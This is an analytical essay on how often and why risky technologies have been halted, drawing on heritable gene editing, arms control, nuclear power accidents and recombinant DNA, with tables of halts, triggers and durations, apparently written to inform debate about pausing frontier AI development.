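The first company known to pursue heritable gene editing was Bootstrap Bio, founded in California around the start of 2024. It hoped to prevent inherited disease and enhance desirable traits, according to the summary of Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). The first to announce such plans publicly was the Manhattan Project, whose founder, the biotechnology entrepreneur Cathy Tie, told NPR (2025) in August 2025 that she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency". The company soon changed its name to Manhattan Genomics and closed in March 2026. Tie blamed "co-founder conflict" in a social media post quoted by Undark (2026), but the press release for her next company, Origin Genomics, mentioned a "constructive conclusion".

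A third company, Preventive, founded by Doudna's former student Lucas Harrington, has raised about $30 million and says it is still in preclinical research. Because the FDA cannot review a trial, Preventive has looked at locations abroad, including the United Arab Emirates, according to USC's *Build-A-Baby*. Tie plans to stay in the United States and has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way round the federal clause (Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*). These laws let patients use some unapproved treatments, but generally only after an initial safety trial, which the clause prevents. Moving abroad therefore looks like the more realistic way to avoid the clause.

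The technique has improved too. In 2026 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University edited embryos with base editing, which swaps single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. The embryos had no large deletions or chromosomal abnormalities, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. But most were mosaic, meaning their cells were not all genetically identical, and embryos stopped developing when the researchers delivered the editor as RNA instead of protein. Egli's team considers clinical use premature. *Nature* published the study in September. The Czech institute IOCB Prague had been supplying editors for it since 2021, according to the institute's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair*.

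For three decades, Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, so the Columbia team used other sources, including the company Genomic Prediction. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic labs and that the new work "opens the floodgates". An American group had edited embryos in 2017, however, so the agreement can't have been very strict. Egli disputes Komor's prediction because his experiments also showed that the method could be toxic, and he thinks that risk is unjustified without a medical need.

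Even an enthusiastic company would have years of work left. Stanford law professor Hank Greely told KTVU that he would want to see many healthy gene-edited monkeys born before anyone tried to make a baby this way (*Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*).

Japan turned its guidelines into law. On 17 July 2026 its parliament prohibited implanting edited embryos in humans or animals, punishable by up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to ten million yen, or both, according to *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. The law also covers embryos made with eggs or sperm grown from stem cells. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies* (2025) traces the ban to an expert report that followed the births in China. Japan added the penalties more than seven years after that breach.

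### Restraint, or little reason to go ahead?

Few couples need heritable editing to have a healthy child who is genetically their own, because IVF clinics can test embryos and transfer one without the disease. If both parents each carry one faulty copy of a gene for a recessive disease such as cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of being affected. With five embryos, the chance that all are affected is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. If one parent has a single copy of a dominant mutation, such as the one for Huntington's disease, each embryo's chance is one in two, and the chance for all five is about 3%. Editing is needed mainly by the rare couples whose embryos would all be affected, for instance because both parents have the same recessive disease.

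Doctors therefore gave up little by complying. Laboratory work supports this explanation, because scientists ignored the 2015 call to stop embryo research as soon as they had useful questions to answer. But laboratory editing was also legal in more places, so the comparison doesn't show how much of doctors' compliance came from weak need and how much from law.

Mitochondrial replacement is a better comparison. It replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply energy, with a donor's. It edits no genes, but daughters can pass the change on, and for some women it is the best hope of having a healthy, genetically related child. Britain dropped its objections once the need was stronger and the method was ready. It legalised the technique in 2015, and doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births by July 2025. The same budget clause blocks the technique in the United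 States, but it did not stop an American doctor from carrying out an embryo transfer in Mexico that led to a birth in 2016.

Law and norms probably mattered more for the few people who wanted to edit embryos than for ordinary fertility doctors, who had no reason to. Rebrikov waited for permission that never came. Preventive would probably not be looking at the Emirates if American law were no obstacle. He Jiankui showed that a determined scientist could start a pregnancy with the tools of 2018, so the immaturity of the technique made births dangerous for the children but not impossible. If safety and stigma had been irrelevant, there would probably have been more attempts by now.

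These explanations also depend on each other. Much of the norm rests on the technique being unsafe, and both the 2015 summit and the 2020 commission made reliable editing a condition for going further. *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021) expected the international agreement to break down if editing became safe and effective. There are already signs of this. In 2026 a columnist, in an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, described scientists who privately favoured a more liberal approach but were mostly too timid to say so. Tie has argued her case in a scientific journal, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *Q&A* describes her earlier company's ambition as a trillion-dollar business. A market that large would have to include parents who want to enhance healthy children, so demand would no longer be limited by the small number of couples with a medical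 need.

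## How often are risky technologies halted?

Nobody has a reliable figure. Several researchers have listed technologies that people halted or never built, but there seems to be no published dataset of serious calls for a halt and their outcomes. A rough count of sixteen such calls gives a success rate between 15% and 75%, depending on which calls are included and what counts as success.

### What to divide by

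The measured rate of halts depends on which technologies are counted. Counting every new technology would make halts look extremely rare, because hardly anyone has wanted to halt most of them. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives ballpoint pens and solar panels as examples of inventions that could hardly threaten humanity. It argues that most technologies escape bans, that frightening ones often face them, and that the bans sometimes work. It gives no figures for how often frightening technologies are banned or how often the bans work.

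A better option is to count serious calls for a halt and measure how often they succeed. People have already called for a halt to frontier AI development, so how often a technology attracts such a call is less useful to know. But it is hard to decide what counts as a single call. The eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering that Herzog and Parson collected could be counted as eighteen failures, or as one long campaign that has partly succeeded.

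### Lists of technologies that people gave up

Matthijs Maas compiled the longest list as an AI governance researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It had about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, held back from or abandoned a technology they had developed or could have developed. Maas rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well the case carried over to advanced AI. He described these ratings as subjective and warned that many of the cases needed "much further analysis and investigation".

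*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives examples of technological restraint. Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for about 250 years. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Soviet officials cancelled an early version of the internet. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

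Many of these examples are not deliberate halts. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it. In other examples, only one country stopped. The United States gave up nuclear-powered cruise missiles, partly because of the risks, but Russia has since developed one.

According to Maas, countries started or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. If each of them accounts for one programme, between 71% and 76% of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. Restraint therefore looks common when we count programmes, but counting by technology gives one failed attempt at prevention, because the leading powers built nuclear weapons and kept them. Counting by technology is more relevant to a coordinated AI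 pause, which also depends on those in the lead.

AI Impacts set a much narrower rule for its collection, the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies only if someone had a lot to gain from a technology and turned it down because of harms that would not have affected them directly. This excludes inventions nobody wanted. It would also exclude an AI company that stopped because its staff feared for their own lives, a reason some advocates of a pause give.

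When AI Impacts last edited its catalogue, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, in October 2023, it listed three cases that the group had investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The group estimated that geoengineering would be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. The catalogue also listed eleven "plausible cases" that the group had not investigated, including fracking, human genetic engineering and airships. AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work. That is a sensible way to find examples, but it can't produce a rate, because the group didn't also look for incentivized technologies that people did pursue.

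The technology writer Kevin Kelly looked at a much longer period and reports finding about 40 large-scale prohibitions in the last thousand years, in The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition*. He counted official bans on a specific technology by a nation, culture or religious group, and concluded that such bans are rare. But his total depends heavily on how he grouped them. Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries with policies against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which could count as one prohibition or 75. Writers also disagree about the facts of individual cases. Kelly says the Japanese gun ban lasted a century, while Maas says it lasted more than twice as long.

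### Missing records and false restraint

Maas thinks that lists like his probably miss many cases and so make restraint look rarer than it was. A weapon that a country decides against is easier to overlook than one it builds, and historians may never learn that anyone considered it. Even when they do, they may assume that the country gave up the weapon because it would not have worked, and would otherwise have raced to build it.

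There are also errors in the other direction, because some abandoned technologies were simply poor. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to a view of petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but a simpler explanation is that the batteries of the time held too little energy for long journeys. He also lists radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. *Death Dust*, a book comparing those programmes with Iraq's and a more ambiguous Egyptian case, raises the possibility that the weapons were inefficient, easy to counter and too expensive to justify. If so, their abandonment is little evidence of whether countries can resist a weapon that works. Maas accepts that cost or doubts about feasibility explain some of his cases, but says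 that in a few the main reason seems to have been risk, treaty commitments or public pressure.

A list of calls for a halt has a different problem, because people remember the successful calls better than the failed ones. Suppose there were 100 serious calls and 10 of them worked. If historians recorded 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures, they would know of 8 successes and 18 failures, and would calculate a success rate of 31% instead of 10%. The eleven biologists who wrote the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA are famous partly because other scientists did what they asked.

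It is hard to say which error is larger overall. When estimating how often calls for a halt succeed, forgotten failed calls probably matter more than forgotten weapons projects. Officials who quietly cancel a weapons project are usually not responding to a public call, so finding more such cancellations would show that restraint is common, but not that campaigns for it work.

### What the arms control record adds

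Attempts to control military technology are the best documented. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list 44 of them, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states did, and describe each outcome in a few words. They could not judge three of the ancient cases. The success rate for the other 41 more than doubles as the definition of success loosens.

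| What counts as success | Attempts | Share of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful without major qualification | 16 | 39% |
| Also "generally" or "largely" successful | 24 | 59% |
| Also mixed or partial results | 29 | 71% |
| Also short-lived or later collapsed | 35 | 85% |

Even the lowest of these figures is probably too high for calls to halt a technology in general. Nearly every attempt on the list led to a treaty, a law or at least a tacit understanding, so the list leaves out proposals that governments ignored. Scharre and Lamberth write that arms control is the exception and that states usually compete without it. Some of the successes were also easy, such as the agreements to keep weapons off the Moon and nuclear weapons off the seabed, where few countries had much reason to put them.

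An AI pause would restrict development, but most of these agreements restrict the use, deployment, number or export of weapons. By Scharre and Lamberth's descriptions, only seven of the 44 attempts restricted testing, development or production, and they rate all seven as at least generally successful. These ratings are encouraging but generous, because one of the seven is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated.

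In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) started with a list of technologies rather than agreements. They listed 24 weapons technologies that states have used since about 1760, including artillery, submarines and cyber weapons, and then looked for efforts to limit each one. Their coding instructions also cover ideas for agreements that governments rejected before negotiations began, which other lists of failures tend to leave out. They used the texts of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to check that they had not missed a technology that states had managed to limit.

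The researchers also left out technologies such as semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers, which have military uses but are not weapons in themselves. They found no agreements to limit such technologies for the sake of arms control, or even serious consideration of any. Including these technologies would have made cooperation look rarer, mostly because states had little to gain from limiting them. It would also have exaggerated the support for the researchers' theory, which predicts that states will struggle to control widely used technologies whose military and civilian versions look alike.

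This is the most systematic dataset on the subject published since 2023, but it can't be used to calculate the missing success rate. Its categories are broad, so "nuclear" counts as one technology even though governments have negotiated separately over tests, missiles and the spread of weapons. It also includes only weapons that states have used or deployed, so a weapon that governments stopped before anyone deployed it can't appear as a separate case.

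*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) is a newer collection of AI systems that organisations abandoned, found by searching a public database of AI incidents for responses such as "suspension", "halted" and "withdrawal". It covers individual systems, whereas a coordinated pause would cover a whole class of technology. It also excludes systems that an organisation later reinstated, so a successful temporary halt would not count.

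### Sixteen calls for a halt

The table below is a provisional count of public calls to stop a specified activity, made by governments or by identifiable groups of experts or campaigners. A call succeeded if the people or countries it was aimed at held back for the full period requested or, if it had no end date, are still holding back. Isolated breaches don't prevent a success. A call partly succeeded if only some of them held back or if they resumed too early, and failed if none of them stopped in response. The last column is a rough judgement of whether anyone was both able and willing to go ahead.

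| Call to stop | Outcome | What happened | Anyone ready to go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests (1958) | Partial | Three powers stopped for 34 months | Yes |
| DDT, a pesticide (1960s) | Partial | Many countries banned it, with an exception for disease control | Yes |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments (1974) | Succeeded | No known refusal | Yes |
| CFCs, which damage the ozone layer (1974) | Succeeded | Every country joined a treaty, though some illegal production followed | Yes |
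| Nuclear tests (1985) | Failed | The United States kept testing | Yes |
| Blinding laser weapons (early 1990s) | Succeeded | Treaty ban in 1995, no known breach | Yes |
| Antipersonnel mines (1992) | Partial | Most countries joined a ban, but several major powers did not | Yes |
| Genetically modified crops (1990s) | Partial | Some countries ban them, others grow them widely | Yes |
| Human reproductive cloning (1997) | Succeeded | No confirmed birth | Doubtful |
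| Solar geoengineering (2010) | Partial | Small releases, but no large-scale use | Not at scale |
| Autonomous weapons (2013) | Failed | Talks continue without binding rules | Yes |
| Gain-of-function research (2014) | Partial | The US government withheld money, with exceptions | Yes |
| Editing embryos in the laboratory (2015) | Failed | Research continued | Yes |
| Pregnancies with edited embryos (2015) | Succeeded | One scientist known to have breached the halt | Yes |
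| Training AI models more powerful than GPT-4 (2023) | Failed | No leading developer paused in response | Yes |
| Mirror organisms (2024) | Succeeded | Nobody has made one | No |

Six of the sixteen calls succeeded (38%), and another six partially succeeded, for a combined rate of 75%. But some of the partial successes are slight. Research Money's *Resistance is futile, or is it?* lists Russia, Peru and Algeria among the countries with strict bans on genetically modified organisms, but these bans have not stopped farmers elsewhere from growing modified crops.

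Stricter rules lower the rate. It is doubtful that anyone was ready to go ahead with cloning, solar geoengineering or mirror organisms. Without the calls on those three, four of the remaining thirteen succeeded (31%). If any known breach also rules out a success, heritable editing and CFCs no longer count as successes, which leaves recombinant DNA and blinding lasers, or two of thirteen (15%).

The choice of rows matters as much as the rule. The calls are not a random sample, since they are well known and several have already been discussed at length. If sixteen similar calls had failed and been forgotten, the 38% would fall to 19%. The mix of calls also matters. Five of them asked rival militaries to give up something that at least some of them wanted: the two on nuclear tests, and those on lasers, mines and autonomous weapons. Only the call on lasers fully succeeded. The 2023 call, a Future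 of Life Institute letter described in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), asked for a pause of only six months and still failed.

### Cases that are hard to classify

The halt on human cloning looks like a clear success. Many countries ban it, including Germany, France and Canada, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human in the decades since Dolly the sheep. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, claimed one in 2002 but never produced evidence. Governments could not agree on a treaty because they disagreed over whether it should also ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34.

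The effect of the human cloning bans is uncertain. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, so an early attempt to clone a person would have needed many women to donate eggs and carry pregnancies that would mostly fail. Few people wanted a clone anyway. The technical barrier has since fallen, and Chinese scientists announced the birth of two cloned monkeys in 2018. The absence of any known attempt to clone a person since 2018 is therefore somewhat better evidence of restraint than the absence of one in the 1990s.

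Avoiding mirror life has so far required little restraint. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and might spread because natural predators could not digest them. They argued that nobody should create such organisms without strong evidence that they would be safe. In July 2026, the US partly answered this call by banning federal funding for such work. But creating mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away when the scientists wrote, so most researchers have given up little by holding back. The call counts as a success only because the coding rule doesn't require anyone to have given anything up.

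Whether calls to halt solar geoengineering have succeeded depends on what they were meant to stop. In 2010 the members of the UN biodiversity convention adopted a non-binding decision against climate-related geoengineering, with an exception for small scientific studies. No country has tried to cool the planet this way, so a call to prevent full deployment has succeeded so far. But the American start-up Make Sunsets has released sulphur dioxide from balloons, so a call to prevent all outdoor releases has failed. Opponents have stopped some outdoor experiments, but scientists have continued to study the idea with computer models, so AI Impacts' essay goes too far in claiming that opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research.

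Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, are the clearest recent failure to halt a risky technology. In 2013 a UN human rights expert, Christof Heyns, called on countries to adopt national moratoria on them, and governments have discussed the subject ever since. On 21 November 2026, a week of talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to spend two more years drawing up possible rules, without settling whether they would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already been used in some conflicts, though not yet widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*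 (2026).

The talks took place under a convention on conventional weapons whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. The campaign against landmines faced the same obstacle, and only 14 countries supported a ban when the convention's members met in 1995. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a treaty separately, and 122 signed it in 1997. Scharre and Lamberth report that 164 countries had joined by 2022, and that states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia has used antipersonnel mines in Ukraine.

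Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the same route, and they would start with far more countries than the mine campaign did. The result would probably be another partial success, because the countries most likely to build the weapons would be the least likely to join.

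## What triggers a halt?

As far as anyone knows, scientists complied with the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA from the start, while thirteen years of campaigning against autonomous weapons have not produced a binding rule. The trigger, meaning the event or warning that leads directly to a halt, may explain part of the difference. Several halts came without an accident, though people commonly assume one is needed. Many serious accidents did not lead to a halt, and some famous nuclear accidents happened in programmes that were already in trouble.

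### Four kinds of trigger

The main cases suggest four kinds of trigger: a warning from experts before anyone is hurt, an accident or near miss, public opposition, and a moment when rival governments both see some advantage in stopping at the same time.

| Halt | Main trigger | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (1974) | Expert warning | Leaders of the field signed the letter |
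| Gain-of-function research (2012) | Expert warning | Governments had no rules ready |
| Gain-of-function research (2014) | Accidents | Critics already opposed the work |
| Gain-of-function research (2025) | Public opposition | Some people blamed Covid-19 on an engineered virus |
| Heritable gene editing (2015) | Expert warning | Many countries already had laws against it |
| Nuclear tests (1958) | Political opening | The public feared fallout |
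| Nuclear tests (1990s) | Political opening | The biggest testers already had plenty of data |

The table is a simplification, because one trigger often leads to another. The public began to fear fallout in 1954, but the superpowers kept testing until 1958, when both governments saw some advantage in stopping. The laboratory accidents of 2014 mattered mainly because they strengthened an argument that critics of gain-of-function research were already making. The 2025 order may not have been a response to a real accident, since nobody has established whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory.

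Expert warnings seem to work best when they come from the people who would have to stop. Several signatories of the 1974 letter gave up experiments they could have done themselves. The scientists who opposed all embryo editing in 2015 worked on somatic cells, so they were asking other people to stop, and embryo researchers carried on.

### Three technologies that people held back from

The three cases AI Impacts has investigated are nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. They are looser examples of restraint than the four main cases because in most places nobody declared a halt.

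AI Impacts published the first two studies under the same title, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). The one on nuclear power describes "almost a de facto moratorium" on new American reactors and estimates the money and lives lost to it. The United States uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. If it moved 20% of that, or 800 TWh, from coal to nuclear power, and better regulation made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, the country would save $16 billion a year. Coal also causes about 25 deaths per TWh, compared with 0.03 for nuclear power, so the switch would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. Replacing natural gas instead would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year and save little money directly.

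The financial estimate is optimistic, because it relies partly on the United States building reactors as cheaply as South Korea, at about a quarter of the current American cost. The German figures need fewer assumptions. According to AI Impacts, the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs, did $1.8 billion of climate damage and caused 1,100 early deaths a year. They valued the avoided accident risks and nuclear waste at about $0.2 billion a year.

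The geoengineering study covers spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year directly, about a thousandth of the benefit it expects by mid-century. Scientists published little on the idea before 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen broke what the group calls a taboo. The number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009. Researchers attempted two outdoor experiments between 2010 and 2023, and campaigners helped to prevent both. The group thinks large countries won't use geoengineering without such experiments to measure the risks.

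AI Impacts estimates that forgoing challenge trials during the Covid-19 pandemic led to the loss of 100,000 to a million lives and $1 trillion to $10 trillion. A study described in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* estimated that these trials would have brought vaccines forward by one to eight months and saved 720,000 years of life for each month gained, or up to 5.76 million in total. British researchers did not infect the first volunteers until early 2021, about a year into the pandemic.

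These estimates assume that challenge trials could have replaced slower ones. Undark's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* reported that some experts doubt challenge trials were needed. Covid-19 was so common that American companies could run ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 participants per vaccine, whereas a challenge trial typically has fewer than 100. If such small trials could not have persuaded regulators, the world lost much less than estimated by not running them.

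### Norms, gatekeepers and blame

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws general lessons from the three studies, though it warns that its author is less confident than the writing sounds. One lesson is that social norms can outweigh very large incentives, especially when they back up a regulation. If Pfizer had defied regulators and infected volunteers with Covid-19, a fine would have been a minor worry compared with the loss of standing among doctors, which might have been severe enough to destroy the company.

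Scientists have the most influence early on, because politicians and the public usually defer to what they see as the official scientific view. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so funding agencies rarely paid for research on it. But a small field can change direction quickly if someone prestigious changes sides, as Crutzen's paper showed. The restraint is now weakening in some places and hardening in others. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) describes growing investment in the idea, but Tennessee and Florida have banned its use and many other US states have considered restrictions, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026). Those bans did not need an accident either, because they came before anyone could deploy the technology at scale.

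AI Impacts also found that regulators get the blame if they approve something harmful but little credit if they approve something useful. Hardly anyone blames them for the benefits lost when they refuse, so they have good reason to refuse. The group thinks this incentive helps explain why challenge trials are rare, since review boards must approve research on human subjects. American law has required such boards since 1974, following the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. People who oppose challenge trials still cite Tuskegee.

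An accident or scandal can thus have a delayed effect. It may stop nothing at the time but lead to the creation of an office whose staff have more to fear from approving a technology than from rejecting it. That office can later block a technology without a new accident or scandal.

### Who would have gained?

AI Impacts' main doubt about its findings is that nobody can tell who could have captured the value that people gave up. The three technologies might have been worth trillions of dollars to the world, but no single company or government would have received most of it. The group is unsure whether the incentive to develop them was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

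Geoengineering shows how wide this gap can be. The group estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year, at most a hundredth of the benefit to the world. An oil company would gain little and might lose customers in the backlash. Vaccine makers also had less reason to hurry than the death toll suggests, because people would still have wanted vaccines two months later. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company cannot charge for.

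The cases are therefore good evidence that societies give up things that would benefit them, but weaker evidence that a company or government will give up a large profit of its own. American power companies are a partial exception, since switching from coal to nuclear power could have saved them money directly. But strict regulation had made new reactors so expensive that switching was no longer a good deal.

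### One accident, several outcomes

The April 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant is the nearest thing to an experiment on how accidents affect technology policy, because it alarmed many countries at once. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak counted anti-nuclear protests in four countries from 1975 to 1989, using one national newspaper in each. The table combines their findings with AI Impacts' accounts of Italy and Finland.

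| Country | Average radiation dose | Protest after Chernobyl | What happened to nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Medium | Surged | A major party turned against it, but the plants stayed open |
| Switzerland | Medium | Rose somewhat | Government postponed a plant; voters backed a ten-year moratorium on new ones in 1990 |
| France | Low | Hardly changed | Expansion continued |
| Netherlands | Low | Did not change | Government postponed a decision on two new plants |
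| Italy | High | Not counted | Voters rejected it in 1987, and all four plants closed by 1990 |
| Finland | High | Not counted | Still supplied over 30% of electricity decades later |

Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute the pattern to politics. Radiation doses do not explain it well, since they were high in both Italy and Finland. Less than a month before Chernobyl, 80,000 Germans had demonstrated against a planned plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, so an organised movement with a target already existed. German state and local governments also contradicted the federal government's reassurances by closing playgrounds and banning fresh vegetables. In France, the authorities claimed that the radioactive cloud had stopped at the border, and few influential people challenged them.

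The Dutch case shows that protest is a poor measure of an accident's effect. The Netherlands held national elections soon after Chernobyl, and the government postponed its decision on new reactors before campaigners could organise against them. Only a few dozen people came to the rallies, perhaps because the delay had already met most of their demands.

French protest against nuclear power in the 1970s was as widespread and intense as elsewhere, according to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, but protesters could not get their way through the courts, the political parties or local government. By 1988 nuclear power supplied 70% of French electricity, slightly more than the government had planned in 1974. The Dutch figure was 5%, against a planned 43%. Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that public opinion followed these results more than it caused them. Opposition grew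 in countries where protest worked, while people elsewhere came to accept nuclear power. Chernobyl probably explains some of the change too, especially in Italy, where supporters outnumbered opponents in 1978 but opponents were far ahead by 1987.

The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan also had uneven effects. Germany decided to close all its reactors and shut the last in April 2023. Japan closed all its reactors but later restarted some, while China and India kept building. Even Ukraine, the site of Chernobyl, came to rely on nuclear power for more than half its electricity, according to the Kennan Institute, a Washington research centre.

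### Did the accidents stop new reactors?

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that growth in the number of operating reactors fell sharply after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Across the 34 countries that had ever built a nuclear power plant, yearly growth fell by an average of 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country, depending on the statistical controls. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, it fell by 0.7 to 1.2.

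The researchers think that fossil-fuel companies exploited public fear. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of the US Congress who received more money from these companies voted against nuclear power more often, mainly when the vote was close. If the researchers are right, an accident can do more damage to a technology when a rival industry stands to gain.

But a reactor takes years to build, so the number in operation is a poor guide to what people decided in 1986. The last order for an American reactor in the twentieth century came in 1978, according to *Nuclear Power*, a report for Congress (Parker and Holt, 2007). Power companies later cancelled that order and every other one placed after 1973. The number of American reactors kept rising into the 1980s only because companies were finishing plants ordered earlier. The halt in orders therefore began before both Chernobyl and the partial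 meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

Construction starts are a better measure. *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014) compared them across 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. It found that Chernobyl reduced them worldwide, though the effect wore off in some groups of countries after ten to thirty years. Three Mile Island had no worldwide effect but a lasting one in the United States, where it most likely prolonged a slowdown that costs had already begun. By AI Impacts' figures, reactors started in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those started in the 1960s. Germany had a similar history and started no new reactors after 1982.

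### Accidents that stopped nothing

Accidents that changed nothing are easy to forget, as are failed calls for a halt. Csereklyei also studied the 1969 accident at Lucens, an experimental reactor in Switzerland, and found no worldwide effect on reactor construction. Several American reactor accidents between the 1950s and the early 1970s drew far less attention than Three Mile Island, although some killed people and Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths.

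*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the difference largely to timing and distrust. *The China Syndrome*, a popular film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. There was little other news that week, and the accident took up 40% of television's evening coverage. Company spokesmen gave reassurances that they soon had to withdraw. Before the accident, about 60% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and 30% opposed it. Afterwards the two sides were about even.

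Secrecy can prevent any reaction. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a secret Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the weapons programme continued. Koopmans and Duyvendak suspect that Chernobyl would have drawn little reaction in the Soviet Union if it had happened before Gorbachev came to power.

Publicity and a high death toll are not enough to trigger a halt either. A gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and made headlines around the world. Governments tightened chemical safety rules, but companies kept making pesticides. AI Impacts cites a figure of about 200,000 deaths for the worst dam failure on record, and countries still build dams. Farmers and cities already depended on both technologies, so the natural response was to make them safer. Few people depended on any particular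 gain-of-function experiment in 2014, which made stopping much easier.

No complete list of serious technological accidents seems to exist, so nobody can calculate what share led to halts. These examples suggest the share is small. An accident probably makes a halt more likely, but mostly where opponents have already organised and can reach someone with the power to act.

### What a halt seems to need

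None of the four triggers is necessary for a halt. The 1974 moratorium happened without an accident or a public campaign, and the 2014 funding pause happened without an agreement between rivals. All the main cases share two other conditions. First, someone could enforce the halt, whether a funding agency, a legislature, a government or a small profession whose members needed one another's approval. Second, the people who decided on it did not expect to lose much, or hoped their rivals would stop too.

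The second condition is nearly a truism, but it helps explain some puzzling cases. Germany's nuclear phase-out cost billions of dollars a year, but the burden was spread across everyone who paid for electricity or breathed the air, while the politicians who chose it faced huge protests against nuclear power. The Reagan administration thought it would lose too much by joining Gorbachev's halt. French protesters were numerous and could point to a frightening accident, but nobody in power would act for them.

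Accidents, prestigious scientists, an organised movement and a rival industry that stands to gain all make a halt more likely, or make it happen sooner. They can substitute for one another, so if one is missing, that is only weak evidence that a halt won't happen.

Halts between rival states are harder to trigger. Despite public fear of fallout, the superpowers jointly stopped nuclear testing only when there was a political opening. There are only a few such cases, so this pattern may not always hold. A near miss can help create an opening, as the Cuban missile crisis probably did for the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty.

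## How long do halts last, and what ends them?

A halt can be too short to be useful. The safety research programme imagined earlier needed a pause of at least three years. Of the six halts with the clearest dates, three lasted at least that long, and two of those are still in force.

The table lists those six, then two national halts to nuclear testing that serve later as a check. It counts months up to early December 2026.

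| Halt | Began | Ended | Stated term | Months | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 | February 1975 | Until scientists understood the risks or could contain them | 7 | Rules |
| H5N1 experiments | January 2012 | January 2013 | 60 days | 12 | Rules |
| Nuclear tests (three powers) | October 1958 | September 1961 | One year | 34 | Soviet defection |
| Gain-of-function funding | October 2014 | December 2017 | Until a new policy, due within a year | 38 | Rules |
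| Heritable gene editing | December 2015 | Still in force | Until safe and widely accepted | 132+ | – |
| US nuclear tests | September 1992 | Still in force | Nine months | 410+ | – |
| Soviet nuclear tests | August 1985 | February 1987 | Five months | 19 | Expiry, after the US refused to join |
| French nuclear tests | April 1992 | September 1995 | From 1993, as long as the US and Russia held back | 41 | French defection |

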